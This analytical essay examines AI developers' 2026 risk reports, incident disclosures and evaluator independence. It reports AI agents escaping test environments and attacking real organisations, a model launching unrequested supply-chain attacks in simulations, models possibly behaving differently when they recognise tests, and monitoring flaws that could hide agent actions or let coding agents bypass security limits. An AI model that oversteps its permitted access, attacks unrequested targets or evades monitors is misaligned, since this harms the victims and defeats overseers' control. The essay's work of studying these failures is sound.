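OpenAI gave a stronger warning about GPT-6 Astra in August 2026, when it announced that the model might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its safety framework. It issued the warning as a precaution and paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. By September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra had reached that level, after the model broke out of a web browser's protections and gained full control of a specially secured operating system.

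Outside tests also showed a large improvement. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges (38%), compared with 34 (15%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, so it was not fully independent. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* compares OpenAI's results with those of outside testers. According to Plushcap's summary of the article, Astra could not break into fully secured targets in some of the outside tests.

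Those failures are the best outside evidence that OpenAI may have rated Astra too high, because OpenAI's Critical level concerns attacks on well-secured systems. But they do not refute the rating, since OpenAI was judging whether Astra could succeed against any such system, and a model that fails against one may still succeed against another.

On 28 September AISI reported that, in simulations, Astra was more likely than earlier OpenAI models to attack targets that nobody had asked it to attack. It used supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software they rely on. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) puts the rate of these attacks at 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI tested a pre-release version without OpenAI's usual filters against cyber misuse, so the figures do not show how often customers would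 see this behaviour.

The outside results therefore support OpenAI's warning about Astra's abilities more than its reassurance about the model's behaviour. According to Plushcap, OpenAI had reported that, on some measures, Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within the limits of a task. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caution that an absence of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable in every setting. It added this nearly three weeks before AISI published its results.

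### Incidents and delayed disclosure

A developer that discloses an incident late can mislead the other members of a pool, even if it never claimed that the risk was low. Without evidence from the incident, their honest estimates may be too low.

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, according to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026). Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* attributes the attack to OpenAI's models and dates it to "last week", so OpenAI's role probably became public within days of OpenAI's finding. OpenAI and METR published separate reports on 26 August, and METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part in the attack.

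OpenAI took a week to trace the attack to its own agents, so it could not have disclosed its role sooner. By then, the victim had already made the breach public. OpenAI had overestimated how well its test environment would contain the agents. That looks like an honest error, unless people at the company privately expected an escape.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during security tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The models were not supposed to have internet access, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* explains. The gap of more than three months is evidence of slow reporting only if Anthropic knew about the break-ins well before July.

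Google did not confirm its model's May break-ins until September, which looks worse. If Google knew about them by early summer, it kept them from the public for months. If it had submitted a risk report to a pool during that time and left them out, that would be selective disclosure.

However, testers can lose control of a model even when they have no commercial interest in it. AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with several models and found that in 10 of those runs, agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. The incident suggests that such failures often come from the difficulty of containing capable agents, whatever the tester's commercial interests.

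One of Anthropic's mistakes did affect a risk rating. In August 2026 the company disclosed that it had overlooked a gap in its misuse filters for eleven months. It then raised its rating of the danger from known chemical and biological weapons, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk that its models would act against their instructions in high-stakes settings, from "very low" to "low".

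The old weapons rating was therefore too low, but Anthropic seems to have been unaware of the gap when it made the rating, and it published the correction itself. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi praised the company for disclosing alarming information that it did not have to, on the assumption that it had not left out anything worse.

### What reviewers found in Anthropic's risk reports

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's own risk assessments. In May 2026, it examined Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development (METR, 2026). METR agreed with the rating but found the evidence for it inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey of how staff used the model, and METR criticised the survey's sample size, the framing of its questions and the limited choice of answers. Anthropic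 had also counted one missing answer as a negative one.

METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the "very low" rating if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the rating because its own tests suggested that the model could not automate research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported it doing so. Anthropic therefore seems to have given the right rating with more confidence than its evidence justified. Developers who pooled only their probabilities could easily miss this problem.

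METR had reviewed another Anthropic report in March, on the risk of Opus 4.6 sabotaging people's work. According to PulseAugur's summary, METR judged that risk low too, but warned that the model might behave differently when it recognises a test.

Anthropic's August report is a rare case where what a company told the public can be compared with what it wrote privately. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). METR also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was a speedup of just under two times, and that the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low but still considered it plausible that the true figure was above two.

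In November METR published its own estimate, which compares the rate at which Anthropic's benchmark scores have risen since October 2025 with the earlier rate. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure was higher than one Anthropic had published with Claude Haiku 5.5 because METR included unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the results of METR's alternative calculations.

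| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public report, August (effect of AI alone) | Below 2 |
| Anthropic's private report, August (effect of AI alone) | Just below 2, plausibly above |
| Anthropic's figure published with Haiku 5.5 (all causes) | 1.7 |
| METR's main estimate, November (all causes) | 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| METR with other analytical choices (all causes) | 1.1 to 2.9 |
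| METR with every developer's models included (all causes) | 1.4 |

METR's estimate does not show that Anthropic's public claim was false. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If progress sped up from 1 to 1.9, AI's share of the increase would be about 0.7, which gives a speed of about 1.7 from AI alone. METR also measured progress up to October, while Anthropic made its claim in August. The clearer fault is that the public version left out Anthropic's doubt about whether the figure was already above two.

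That omission may have mattered for the company's own rules. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and concluded that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic therefore had a reason to prefer a figure below two. But it was also preparing to sell shares, and investors might have welcomed news of faster progress.

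The private report is the closest outsiders have come to seeing what a developer believes, and it differed only slightly from the public one. It is an imperfect guide, because Anthropic may have written it expecting a reviewer to read it. Individual employees also had very different impressions. Infobae reports that staff estimated in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, and that METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence.

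Some outside experts had been further off than Anthropic. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Outside experts can make honest mistakes too, so people pooling assessments should not assume that a developer is exaggerating whenever its estimate is higher than the experts'.

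METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers cannot check most of METR's reasoning. METR could still publish its main conclusions and tell readers when they depended on missing material. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details would show other developers how to speed up, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

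### Findings from embedded evaluators

OpenAI tried out embedded evaluation between 21 July and 11 August, when METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to examine how the company monitors its agents. They published a summary on 22 October. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found a flaw that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors, and a possible way for coding agents to get around security limits.

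Any risk estimate that relied on that monitoring would have been too low, even if OpenAI had reported it honestly. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public received only a broad summary, from which the company could remove sensitive information. The evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed.

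On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised in September. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports, partly on whether models secretly work against their developers.

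Apollo has better publication terms than the evaluators had in the summer. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation to publish anything it learned only from talking to employees, but it can disclose a refusal to confirm.

### Whether the reviewers are independent

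Critics also question the reviewers' independence. The American Conservative points out that METR gets some of its funding from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. The magazine also reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture, a consulting company, $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. Tom's Guide instead reports that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over that period.

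Accenture has the clearer conflict of interest. Anthropic will pay it directly for the evaluation, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture might hesitate to publish a damaging finding about a partner whose products help it win customers.

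METR states in *Featured Research* that it accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although AI companies have given it access to their models and free computing credits. It relies on donations, according to Chan and Huamani in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*. This answers the charge that AI companies pay METR for its reviews, but not the concern about a donor's personal ties to Anthropic.

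METR's published work gives mixed evidence. It has criticised Anthropic's methods, disclosed the company's redactions and suggested that Anthropic may have passed a warning threshold without acknowledging it. But in its reviews in March, May and November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low or very low. Anthropic may have been right each time, or METR may have found it easier to criticise the evidence than the conclusion.

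Reviewers can also depend on companies without taking their money. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, told Axios that companies give evaluators access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side". Axios also reports that some testers now get days with a model before its release, down from weeks. A reviewer that angered a developer could lose access to its next model, which gives even an unpaid reviewer some reason to be lenient.

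Even an independent reviewer may not have enough staff. METR has a six-person team with employee-level access to Anthropic. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs compared this with the resident teams that examine large banks and concluded that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security was more enthusiastic and hoped such access would become standard. A small team can still uncover serious problems, as the two researchers at OpenAI did. But if it reports nothing on a subject, developers who pool their assessments should not treat that as evidence that the risk is low.
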